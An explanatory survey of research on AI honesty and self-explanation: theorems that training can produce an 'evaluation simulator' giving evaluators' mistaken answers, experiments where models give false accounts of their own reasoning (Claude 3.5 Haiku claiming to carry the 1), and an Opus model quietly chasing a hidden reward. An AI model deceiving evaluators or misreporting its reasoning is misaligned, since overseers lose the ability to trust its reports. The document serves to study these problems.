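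Theorem 5.1 corresponds to the 50 learnable errors. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, under some training condition, the most probable value of E differs from the most probable value of Y, given what the system observes. In that case every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. The reward is highest when the answer matches E, so a robustly capable system gives the evaluator's answer. But the system's model of the world is accurate enough to assign a higher probability to a different answer, so the answer it gives is not the honest one.

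That last step relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that a system which performs well enough under every change in its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. Theorem 5.1 therefore needs the same assumptions:

- The system makes one decision and receives one reward.
- No single policy is best under all conditions.
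- The answer doesn't influence anything else that affects the reward.

Even then it holds for "almost all" such environments, a technical phrase that allows for rare exceptions.

Theorem 5.2 corresponds to the 1,000 correct annotations. The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes mistakes under some other condition. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable systems, meaning that for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

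The proof uses what Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals lead to the same best behaviour under every training condition. The two goals here are:

U_honest = 1 if the answer is the most probable value of Y given what the system observes, and 0 otherwise

U_eval = 1 if the answer matches E, and 0 otherwise

As long as the evaluator is always right, a policy is optimal for U_eval exactly when it is optimal for U_honest. A system that is optimal for U_eval under all conditions, including those outside training, is therefore also optimal for U_honest within training. It counts as robustly capable, so an indifferent training strategy may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, as in the chess position with the mistyped number, this system gives the evaluator's answer and scores 0 on U_honest.

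Despite the word "impossibility", the second theorem rules out only a guarantee that training will avoid the simulator. This result depends largely on the assumption of indifference, which is that training could produce any system with the best score. Given that assumption, it only remains to show that the simulator is one of those systems. Theorem 5.1 has a much stronger conclusion, but it applies only to systems that get the highest possible reward, so it would not cover a real network that scored 960 out of 1,000.

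Friedl and colleagues also prove that if a system is capable enough and its observations determine the value of Y, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Correct feedback during training therefore rewards honesty, but it rewards the simulator equally.

### From facts about the world to a system's own reasons

The theorems cover questions about the value of a variable, such as whether the sun was shining. Friedl and colleagues leave out questions about causal structure, and "Why did the engine play A?" is one. They also assume that the system and the evaluator share the same set of variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them.

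We can restate the causal question as a question about the value of a variable. We list the states in the engine that might matter, fix a replacement value for each, and let R be the smallest set of states whose replacement changes the move. If several sets are equally small, we need a rule for choosing between them. Each position then has its own value of R, which is the answer to "What was the reason?" The proof of Theorem 5.2 carries over fairly easily, because it requires only two explainers that agree wherever the evaluator checks them.

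Unlike the weather, R depends on which replacement values someone picks and whether they hold backups fixed during the test. If an annotator and the developer choose differently, an explainer could be right by one standard and lose points under the other.

The argument works best when one program explains the moves of another and the developer has stopped training the program that plays. R is then a fact about the world that training the explainer does not change. When a system explains its own decisions, training on the explanations may change the computation that they describe. Suppose the loan program uses the same weights for decisions and explanations, and is rewarded for mentioning debts. Its decisions might start to depend on debts too. That would make the explanations more faithful by changing the reason. A bank might welcome this, but Friedl and colleagues proved their theorems for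 a different situation.

The assumption of shared variables is harder to meet. Christiano gave the example of a system that tracks bacteria, used by people who only know the concept of being sick. "Alice is sick" is the best available translation, but it leaves out which bacteria she has, so what happens to her next will look random to them. Researchers call this ontology mismatch, because the system represents the world in different categories than the people do.

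Chess and Go networks may present the same problem. If AlphaZero uses a concept that is missing from an annotator's list, a faithful explainer has to pick the nearest entry, perhaps "the bishop provokes a weakness". It gives a human-style description because the list has nothing more accurate. Conversely, someone may ask whether KataGo thought a group was alive when the network computes only something that usually coincides with the group being alive. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the system's model, and they leave the question open.

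There may also be no faithful explainer for training to find. The explainer in the chess example could read the record of the search. The Frogger network had no such record, so it could at most give the most likely reason for an action in that situation. Such an answer can be honest by the definition above, like the referee's. But the most likely reason for dodging a car is also the reason a sensible player would give, so the honest answer and the evaluator's answer are the same.

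Even a system with access to all of its own activations may lack the information to report its operative reasons, because those reasons depend partly on what it would have decided in other states. In the notation from the loan example, a single run contains the state z and the decision d = h(z), but not h(z′), the decision that would have followed from a different state. To report its operative reasons, a system must have learned something about how its decisions would change, or be able to work it out. A chess engine's search record often contains enough information to work this out, because it includes the scores of the rejected moves. A neural network doesn't necessarily keep a similar record.

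### Replies to the argument

Many researchers would reject the assumption that training favors neither outcome. Some networks are easier to find than others that get the same score, and Christiano reported in 2021 that a large share of the optimists he had talked to expected capable systems to honestly report their beliefs. "Say what you know" seems a simpler rule than "work out what the evaluator believes and say that".

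A preference for simplicity could even outweigh some learnable errors. Suppose training minimises the number of lost points plus λ times the length in bits of the explainer's shortest description. If the faithful explainer's description is Δ bits shorter, training favours it in the chess example whenever λΔ is more than 50. Theorem 5.1 still holds but doesn't apply here, because an explainer that loses 50 points is not robustly capable.

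But the honest policy may not be simpler than one that mimics human answers. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano, compares two systems that draw the same conclusions about the world and differ only in the last step. The honest system translates its conclusions into ordinary language, while the mimic finds among them a prediction of what a person would answer and repeats it. The mimic can treat the question as a string of characters, but the honest system needs a full mapping between its own representations and language. In figures Christiano made up as an illustration, the mapping takes 10,000 bits and the mimic's last step takes 1,000.

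A system that models people must already represent a lot about language, and the honest system might be able to reuse that knowledge. This could remove the mimic's advantage, although it wouldn't give the honest system one. Reuse may also fail. A system that models people as collections of neurons may have no knowledge of language in a form it could easily reuse. If it instead models how people reason, including their mistakes, the simplest way to reuse that model would copy the mistakes too.

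Christiano had proposed a training method to get around this. Developers would train both last steps together and learn the system's model of people on the condition that the two steps agree on a set of checked questions. He hoped that this condition would specify much of how people use language, so the honest step would need almost nothing extra. The follow-up work found several ways for training to satisfy such a condition without that benefit. For example, one version required agreement only on questions that a person could understand. Training could meet this requirement by modelling a person who understands nothing, a problem the follow-up calls "basically fatal" to that version.

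For chess moves, either kind of explanation could be simpler to learn. A small program trained from scratch might learn to read the engine's search record more easily than it could learn what human players would say. A language model has already learned from a great deal of human commentary, so it has much of what it needs to simulate a player's explanation before anyone rewards it for explaining. The argument from simplicity is therefore weaker for language models, which are also the systems that developers most often train to explain themselves.

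Other people would try to improve the evaluators so that they no longer make learnable mistakes. If the annotators make 10 such errors instead of 50, the simulator's lead falls to 10 points, which a modest preference for simplicity might outweigh. The annotators could also decline to score positions they aren't sure about. If they skip the 50 difficult ones, both explainers score 950 out of 950. Christiano similarly suggested correcting the system only when one answer is unambiguously worse than another. Skipping unclear cases removes the penalty for accurate reports but leaves the two explainers tied.

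To break the tie, the developer can add positions in which a quick annotator would be wrong but careful investigators would find the real reason. With 100 of these, the faithful explainer scores 1,100 and the simulator of quick annotators scores 1,000. But a simulator of the careful investigators also scores 1,100. Christiano hoped that this simulator would be more complicated, especially if the investigators used other AI systems, and that training would be less likely to produce it.

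An evaluator also has to be better at judging what the system computed. A stronger chess player will give better justifications for a move but may know no more about what the engine calculated. Theorem 5.2 needs only one condition outside training where the evaluator goes wrong. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar worry about adding more cameras to the SmartVault, which seems sensible to them but may stop working once the system's plans are sophisticated enough.

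A more direct reply is to use the network's internal states in the feedback. This rejects the premise that the reward depends only on behaviour, or equivalently that the operative reason is hidden from the evaluator. Arbital considers letting the overseer see the system's thought processes, and notes that the overseer would need some understanding of how the system is built. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes using probes to search for patterns in a network's activations that indicate the truth even when its output is false. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from such methods as future work.

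Probes alone can't show what a network used, so feedback about the actual reasons for an action has to come from interventions. A developer could reward an explanation for matching the measured effect of an intervention. A developer could also reward a description of an activation when another network can reconstruct the activation from it. That method uses internal states too, but it doesn't test what effect the activation had.

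The measurement then becomes the evaluator, and a network can learn to predict its errors just as it can learn to predict an annotator's. Suppose the developer replaces the annotators with an automatic test that changes one number in the engine at a time. In five of the 1,000 positions, a backup takes over when the test changes a number, so the test gives the wrong reason. A simulator of the test scores 1,000 and the faithful explainer scores 995. But the developer can look for those five positions by changing numbers in pairs, a check he could not run on an annotator's opinion.

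## Language models asked how they chose a move or added two numbers

Unlike the network that explained Frogger moves, a language model can explain its own answers. It uses the same weights to answer and to explain, and it can draw on the activations that produced the answer while it writes the explanation. So it might be able to report its actual reasons. Researchers have checked this on tasks where they know enough about the computation to recognise a wrong explanation.

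### Four tasks without written reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs once through all its layers in what is called a forward pass. A model that has to answer immediately must do its work inside these passes, where nobody can read it.

In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) trained two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer this way on four tasks that a model can learn to do in a single pass.

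| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Increased Sort | 4 to 8 different numbers from 1 to 100 | The numbers in increasing order |
| Subtracted Table Lookup | Two tables and a pair of Greek letters | A colour |
| Hot Square Capture | A position in an invented board game | A move |
| Chess | A puzzle from the website Lichess | The first move of the solution |

Sorting was the easy case. If a model couldn't explain that, it probably couldn't explain anything harder.

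In the lookup task, the first table gives a number for each letter and the second gives a colour for each number. The model has to find both numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and look up the difference. Suppose α is 3, β is 11, 8 is blue and 14 is red. The right answer for α and β is blue, because 11 − 3 = 8. The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model has to learn it from examples. The tables change every time, so it can't memorise the colours. Ryd and colleagues chose this design because they think a model has to compute the difference to solve the task. An explanation that leaves out the difference therefore probably omits part of the computation, rather than describing another method.

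Hot Square Capture is played on a 4 × 4 board. Each player has one piece, which moves one square up, down or sideways, and a player wins by capturing the other piece. A piece can capture only from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. Ryd and colleagues used minimax to find the best moves in all 480 positions.

They trained the models on examples of correct answers, mixed with ordinary instructions and replies so that the models could still answer questions. They then measured how often each model did the task correctly, and asked it to justify the answer it had just given and describe what its move had changed on the board. In a separate conversation, they asked it for the rules of the task, except in chess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the rules, judged the explanations. The researchers used its judgments only as a measurement and didn't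 reward the models for explaining well.

### Right answers and wrong rules

Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the explanations for chess and Hot Square Capture did not improve. The models made up rules, such as one reply's rule that a move was valid if it landed on an "empty piece" and the square between the two pieces was hot. Ryd and colleagues conclude more generally that the models could not give a correct reason for their answers, with sorting as a partial exception.

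Both models could explain the sorting, but not reliably, and they sometimes described a kind of alphabetical order instead. Even the correct explanations are weak evidence, because the model could read its sorted list when it explained the order and could have worked out the rule from that. Increasing order is also the first rule most people would guess.

Ryd and colleagues found a clearer case of guessing in another version of the lookup task, where the models had to add the two numbers. After training, the models gave the correct rule a substantial fraction of the time. The researchers later realised that the models had guessed it about as often before training.

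Suppose a model writes "add the two numbers" in 40 of 100 replies before training and in 40 of 100 afterwards. A judge who saw only the replies from after training would count 40 correct explanations. These may be accurate, since the trained model probably does add the numbers. But the model gave this explanation just as often before it learned to add them for this task, so the replies are no evidence that it can report what it learned. Training the model to subtract would be a better test, because subtraction is a less obvious guess.

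Ryd and colleagues also trained both models on Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs instead of supplying examples to copy. The models could write out their reasoning before giving a move, and the researchers expected this to produce coherent reasons. Both models learned to play the game, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the correct rules or the reasons for its moves afterwards. Llama gave incorrect rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it was not aware of any, as both models had before training. A commenter on the post found this unsurprising, because writing "I know the rules" would not have earned the model a higher reward.

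It is less clear that the models had the kind of reason they were expected to report. Ryd and colleagues use "correct reasoning" to mean reasoning that they are sufficiently confident is happening inside the model, and they acknowledge that they could be wrong. In Hot Square Capture, the rules explain why a move is good, but a network could memorise good moves for many of the 480 positions without representing hot squares. In that case, an explanation that mentioned hot squares would justify the move without describing how the model chose it, and the model would be closer to the truth if it denied knowing the rules. This objection applies less to the lookup task because the tables keep changing.

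The models had also learned the tasks very narrowly. For example, they did notably worse when they had to insert a new number into a sorted list. Ryd and colleagues suggest that this could make a task harder to explain. The long chess training also made the models worse at explaining chess moves coherently, and they lost this ability completely when the ordinary instructions weren't mixed into the training. A bad explanation of a chess move may therefore show that training damaged the model's ability to discuss chess, rather than that it can't report its reasons.

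One commenter suspected that models trained to reason would do much better. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is such a model and had come out only half a year earlier. Still, neither model is large, and another commenter expected different results from larger models and from tasks they had not been directly trained on.

### A judge that checks the board

Ryd and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable record of a model's reasoning to use in training it to explain itself, so training on a substitute teaches "what we think verbalization looks like".

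Ryd and colleagues propose a better substitute, which they have not tried. A developer would start with the model that outputs only chess moves and reward it for explanations that a language-model judge finds sensible. The judge would check in particular whether the explanation correctly describes the board and the effects of the move. The developer would then test whether the model had also become better at reporting its internal states on unrelated tasks. The researchers say the proposal depends on the assumption that an explanation people can follow is also the model's actual reasoning, which they say "is not obvious".

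This judge, like the fact-checkers for chess commentary, would check the explanation against the board, not against the computation that produced the move. Suppose the model sacrifices its queen because the pieces around the enemy king form a familiar pattern in which queen sacrifices often work. It then explains that the sacrifice drives the king into the corner, where a knight gives checkmate. The judge can confirm every step of this explanation, although the model may not have computed any of them before it moved.

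The model could easily work out reasons for the move later. It had only a few forward passes in which to write the move, but a long explanation gives it hundreds. The judge's reward would encourage it to use them to analyse the position again, regardless of what had produced the move. The model would get better at explaining chess positions, but not at reporting its own computation.

A developer could check for this by inserting another program's move into the conversation as if the model had chosen it, much as Johansson and Hall's experimenters swapped the photographs. If the judge scored the explanations of the inserted moves just as highly, a high score would not be evidence that the model was reporting on its own choice. The proposed test on unrelated tasks is useful for the same reason, provided the model can't get the answers by analysing a board.

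One commenter suggested a different reward, based on whether the model's reasoning leads an untrained copy to the same answer. Another pointed out that the model could then write "I will output X". He preferred a single set of instructions for all problems, so that it couldn't reveal any particular answer. In the lookup task, useful instructions would have to mention subtraction. This method would test whether a rule reproduces the model's answers, which is more than the chess judge would do. But in Hot Square Capture, an untrained copy could play correctly from the rules even if the trained model had memorised its moves.

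### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ryd and colleagues had to infer the computation from the task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one more directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59.

They found that the model computes the approximate size of the total and its last digit in parallel. One path adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a total near 92. The other adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and gets a total ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

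This works whenever the rough estimate is good enough. If the estimate r is less than 5 away from the true total and the last digit d is correct, then the total is

d + 10 · round((r − d) / 10)

Here the formula gives 5 + 10 · round(8.7) = 95. The network can reach 95 without calculating this formula, because each path makes the answers that fit it more likely, and 95 fits both.

People usually learn a different method at school. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. Haiku's parallel paths don't need a carrying step because the rough total already includes the extra ten.

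Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. The model replied that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The researchers traced the computation behind 95 in this longer conversation and found the same paths as before.

The reply fully justifies the answer. It is also partly right about the computation, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the paths that the researchers found don't include carrying the 1 or adding up the tens column. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different ways in which the model learned to add and to explain. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe the school method, while it learned to add through whatever weight changes made correct answers more likely.

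### From the graph to the model

The case against the model's explanation depends on how well the researchers know what the model computed. They used the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead of tracing paths through the model's neurons, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The method starts by training a second network, called a replacement model, to imitate parts of the language model.

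Language models have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The replacement model imitates the MLP layers using units called features, up to 30 million of them for Haiku. Training rewards it for matching the MLP layers' outputs and penalises it for using many features at once, so only a few hundred are active at each token, and people can often work out what each one responds to.

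The researchers draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt, showing how the active features contribute to one another and to the answer. The contribution from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. The researchers remove the less important features, then group and label the rest by hand, using labels such as "a number near 36".

Feature labels are easier to check in addition than in most tasks. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which ones activated each feature. This showed that some of their labels were wrong. Based on ordinary text, they had thought one feature responded to totals ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9.

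They also give a mathematical reason for the network to need features like this one. A feature becomes active when the sum of its inputs is above zero. Suppose the first number a contributes p(a) and the second number b contributes q(b), and the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) > 0

and therefore

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be above zero, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A network can't recognise every pair that adds up to 5 in one such step. It first needs features for narrower combinations, which work like entries in an addition table.

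A graph of the replacement model can still be wrong about the original. In the largest version for Haiku, the average normalised error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs was 21.7%. The researchers add a correction for each prompt so that the final answers match exactly, but matching answers don't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

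Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. When they reversed the activations of the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. When they reversed the features for "ends in 9", it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in that column would give 92. They warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

Neither result shows much about carrying. If a person using the school method misread the 6 as a 9, they would add 39 and 59 and also get 98. Haiku also appears to add 36 to 1959 when it predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and it uses the same feature for adding a 6 and a 9. Replacing that feature with one for adding two 9s changes the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature affects the last digit, but it doesn't show much about carrying, because the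 school method with the same misreading would also give 1998.

Another intervention distinguishes the methods better. When the researchers reversed the features that combine a 6 with a 9, Haiku's answers spread over a range of about 5, so something else was still keeping the total close to 95. A person who lost the result of the last column would also lose the carried 1, and could no longer tell whether the total was in the eighties or the nineties. Reversing the features for either last digit also left the rough-size path mostly intact, and reversing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. These effects on other features are less independent evidence, because the intervention method can partly guarantee that the effects match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effects on the model's answers more important.

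Replacing the feature for a 6 and a 9 with one for a 6 and a 0 would be a cleaner test. Nothing would then need carrying, so the school method would give 86, while the parallel paths would tend to give 96, the closest number to 92 that ends in 6. We have good evidence that Haiku has a path for the size of the total that doesn't depend on the last column, but weaker evidence that it doesn't carry anywhere else, because the graph captures only part of the computation.

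### Addition in other models

Researchers who used other methods and models have also found ways of adding that don't follow the school method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the last of which is also one of the models in the Ryd experiments. They found that the models' activations represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

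cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They propose that the models add numbers by adding angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at the same place as 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 is at the same place as 9, at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The full turn is the ten that a person would carry. It is lost on this circle, so the size of the total has to come from elsewhere, such as the circle with T = 100.

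Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by changing the first number in a sum, running GPT-J on the new sum, and replacing the new number's activation with the one their formula predicted for the original number. At the most effective layer, this raised the model's score for the original answer by 7.21 on average. Using the original number's actual activation raised it by 8.34, so the formula captures most of what the model uses.

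*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure, and that each neuron promotes answers that fit some simple pattern. Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics in Haiku and describe how these heuristics build on one another. They also see their results as broadly consistent with the clock, although some of Haiku's features, such as one for totals that start with 9, don't fit on any of its circles.

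Some models do seem to keep track of carrying. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews the dispute over whether models follow an algorithm or use heuristics, and lists earlier studies that found components for carrying in models with about 7 billion parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes interventions on the parts of a model that produce each digit, including some that should make it carry a 1. The results suggest that largely separate circuits produce the digits and that another mechanism probably handles carrying.

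*The Shape of Addition* (2026) looks at sums of several numbers. For each column, it distinguishes the sum r of the digits, the number c carried into the column and the correct digit s, so that

s = the last digit of r + c

In the tens column of 36 + 59, r is 8, c is 1 and s is 9. The model's activations form a cluster for each digit it might write, and within each cluster they separate by c. Like the chess probe results, these clusters show that the information is present, but they don't show on their own that the model uses it.

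"I carried the 1" may be mostly wrong about how Haiku adds 36 and 59 but closer to the truth for another model or a longer sum, so this example doesn't show that language models never carry.

### Habits that models can report

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's explanation of its answer can't reflect how it reached that answer. The model writes the explanation in another run, by predicting more text. Sarkar argues that if this run has no access to the activations or weights behind the answer, the model can't report them. He suggests calling these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain.

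The argument depends on that "if". In the standard design, attention layers give the computation at each new token access to the activations at earlier tokens, including those where the model computed its answer. This access isn't enough for an accurate report, as Haiku's account of its addition shows, but it means we can't rule out accurate reports just because the explanation comes later.

There is also evidence that models can report some things they have learned. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a particular behaviour without training them to describe it. A model trained on examples of insecure code could write "The code I write is insecure". This is harder to dismiss as a guess than the addition rule in the lookup task, because one wouldn't normally expect a model to write that about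 its own code.

The same paper describes Binder and colleagues' finding that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the others had been trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer doesn't have.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that would produce this ability. They kept a model's weights W fixed and trained only a small addition to them:

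W + uvᵀ

Here u and v are lists of numbers, and uvᵀ is the grid formed by multiplying every entry of u by every entry of v. Adding one such grid was enough, and the researchers could reproduce nearly all of its effect by adding a single list of numbers to the model's activations. But the ability was specific to each kind of task, with separate representations for different tasks.

These models report a disposition, meaning what they tend to do across many inputs. In the loan program's notation, a disposition is a fact about which decisions d the model makes for different inputs x, not about the state z that produced one of them. As with the remark about the chess program's queen, a programmer can't tell from "The code I write is insecure" which part of the computation put a particular flaw in a particular line.

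A commenter on the Ryd experiments suggested a reason dispositions are easier to report. People who choose risky lotteries often call themselves risk-takers, so a model trained to choose such lotteries may learn to write as a risk-taker would, which affects both its choices and how it describes itself. But no familiar type of person turns Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them, so the model may learn the subtraction without learning to write about it. The commenter called this a very rough intuition, and nobody in the discussion reported testing it.

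Some reports come closer to an operative reason. Ryd and colleagues mention research in which models fine-tuned to estimate house prices could state how much weight they had been trained to give each factor. A weight is still a general fact about the model, but we can use it to predict how an estimate would change if the house had one more bedroom. A similar report from the loan program might show that it gives a postcode more weight than debts. The man whose application it refused would then know what to investigate, although he would still have to change the postcode and run the program again to find out whether the postcode had decided his case.

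## Descriptions of a network's internal states, scored by prediction and by reconstruction

When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation alone doesn't show whether the model drew on the activations that produced the answer. Researchers have therefore built tools that turn activations into pictures or sentences. They also need a way to judge how good these descriptions are, and for a long time people mostly judged them by eye.

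One such tool is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. If a network identifies a bird and the map highlights the bird, the map looks right. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of making these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until the network could no longer recognise anything. The map should then have changed completely. Some methods passed this test. With others, including guided backpropagation, the map still showed a clear outline of the bird, much as a simple edge detector would.

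A person judging those maps by eye would have approved of them because there was a bird in the image, regardless of what the network had learned. Results like this gave researchers a reason to want scores that don't depend on whether an explanation looks right. One option is to test whether a description predicts when part of a network will be active. Another is to test whether a second network can rebuild an activation from its description.

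### Labels that predict a neuron's activity

A neuron is a single unit in a network, and its activity is one of the numbers in an activation. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short label for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 first read passages in which a neuron had been very active and wrote a label for what they had in common. It was then given only the label and some new passages, and guessed how active the neuron would be at each token. These guesses are called simulated activations. The label's score was

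score = correlation(simulated activations, real activations)

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activity, and a score of 0 means they are unrelated to it. Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8.

Scoring a label by how well it predicts a neuron's activity is better than asking people whether the label sounds right, because a well-written label that predicts badly still gets a low score. But a label can predict well by describing something that usually accompanies what the neuron responds to. For example, a neuron might be active on numbers after a dollar sign, and GPT-4 might label it "prices". In a test passage of 1,000 tokens, the neuron is active on 100 and the label predicts activity on 100, with 95 in common. If we count each token as either active or inactive, the correlation is about 0.94. In a British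 newspaper article of the same length, the label again predicts activity on 100 tokens, but most of the prices are in pounds and the neuron is active on only five of those tokens. The correlation falls to about 0.21.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that Bills and colleagues acknowledged this problem. Testing labels on more varied text would help, and probably change "prices" to "numbers after a dollar sign". But even a label with a perfect score has the same limit as the AlphaZero probes, because it doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the neuron's activity.

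Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels in two ways. They checked whether neurons were active on the text that their labels described and inactive on other text. They also replaced a neuron's activation with its activation from a different text, to see whether the network's behaviour changed as the label implied. Even the labels that had looked most reliable contained many errors, and the researchers found little or no evidence that the neurons had the expected effects. A label could still be right about a neuron that has little effect alone, since a network may spread the same information over many neurons, but that neuron would not by itself explain the network's decision.

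Researchers have since largely moved from neurons to features, like those in the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They still usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, so they can mistake a correlate for what the feature represents. In work from 2025, researchers treated the label as a hypothesis and tested it by intervention. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for Texas was active when Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Šekrst and Geld regard this as the best available standard, but point out that it takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt.

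### Rebuilding an activation from English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that needs no list of labels. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both made from the language model under study. The verbalizer describes an activation in English, and the reconstructor estimates the original activation from that description alone. In its announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

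If z is the activation, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, then the description e and the reconstruction ẑ are

e = V(z)

ẑ = R(e)

The error is ‖z − ẑ‖², the sum of the squared differences between matching numbers in z and ẑ. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error, and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the verbalizer, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

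The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖z − ẑ‖²) / (average of ‖z − z̄‖²)

Here z̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced z̄ would get an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would get 1. If the error were 0.50 when always producing z̄ and 0.15 when using the descriptions, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

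This score does not require the descriptions to be in English. The two networks could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy out the text that the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two measures to keep the descriptions readable. The first is a warm start, in which they train both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 before any reinforcement learning. Claude reads a passage up to a certain token and lists the features of the text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at that token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

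The second measure is a penalty for drifting away from that starting style. In simplified form, the verbalizer's reward becomes

−‖z − ẑ‖² − β · KL

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next token have moved from those it had after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Reconstruction therefore doesn't select for readable text, which has to come from the summaries and the penalty.

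The summaries also affect what the descriptions are about. Claude wrote them from the text, without access to the activations, and was prompted to focus on what a model must be "thinking about". Like the people who explained Frogger moves, it gave a plausible account of someone else's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Reinforcement learning then changes the descriptions in ways that help the reconstructor, so the final text does more than imitate the summaries, but much of its vocabulary still comes from Claude's guesses.

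### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 typically writes a second line ending in "rabbit". When they applied the verbalizer to Opus at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues had already found, by other means, that Haiku 3.5 plans this rhyme in advance.

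To test whether this mattered, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They gave both versions to the reconstructor and calculated the difference between the results:

Δ = R(edited e) − R(original e)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the real activation at the line break and let Opus continue. With a large enough multiple, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some lines were strange, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus but consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5.

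The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might simply have pushed the model towards that word. Another experiment avoids this problem by changing the word for the incentive instead of the word for the answer. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, while the verbalizer's descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, calculated Δ as before and added it to the activation at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random list of numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

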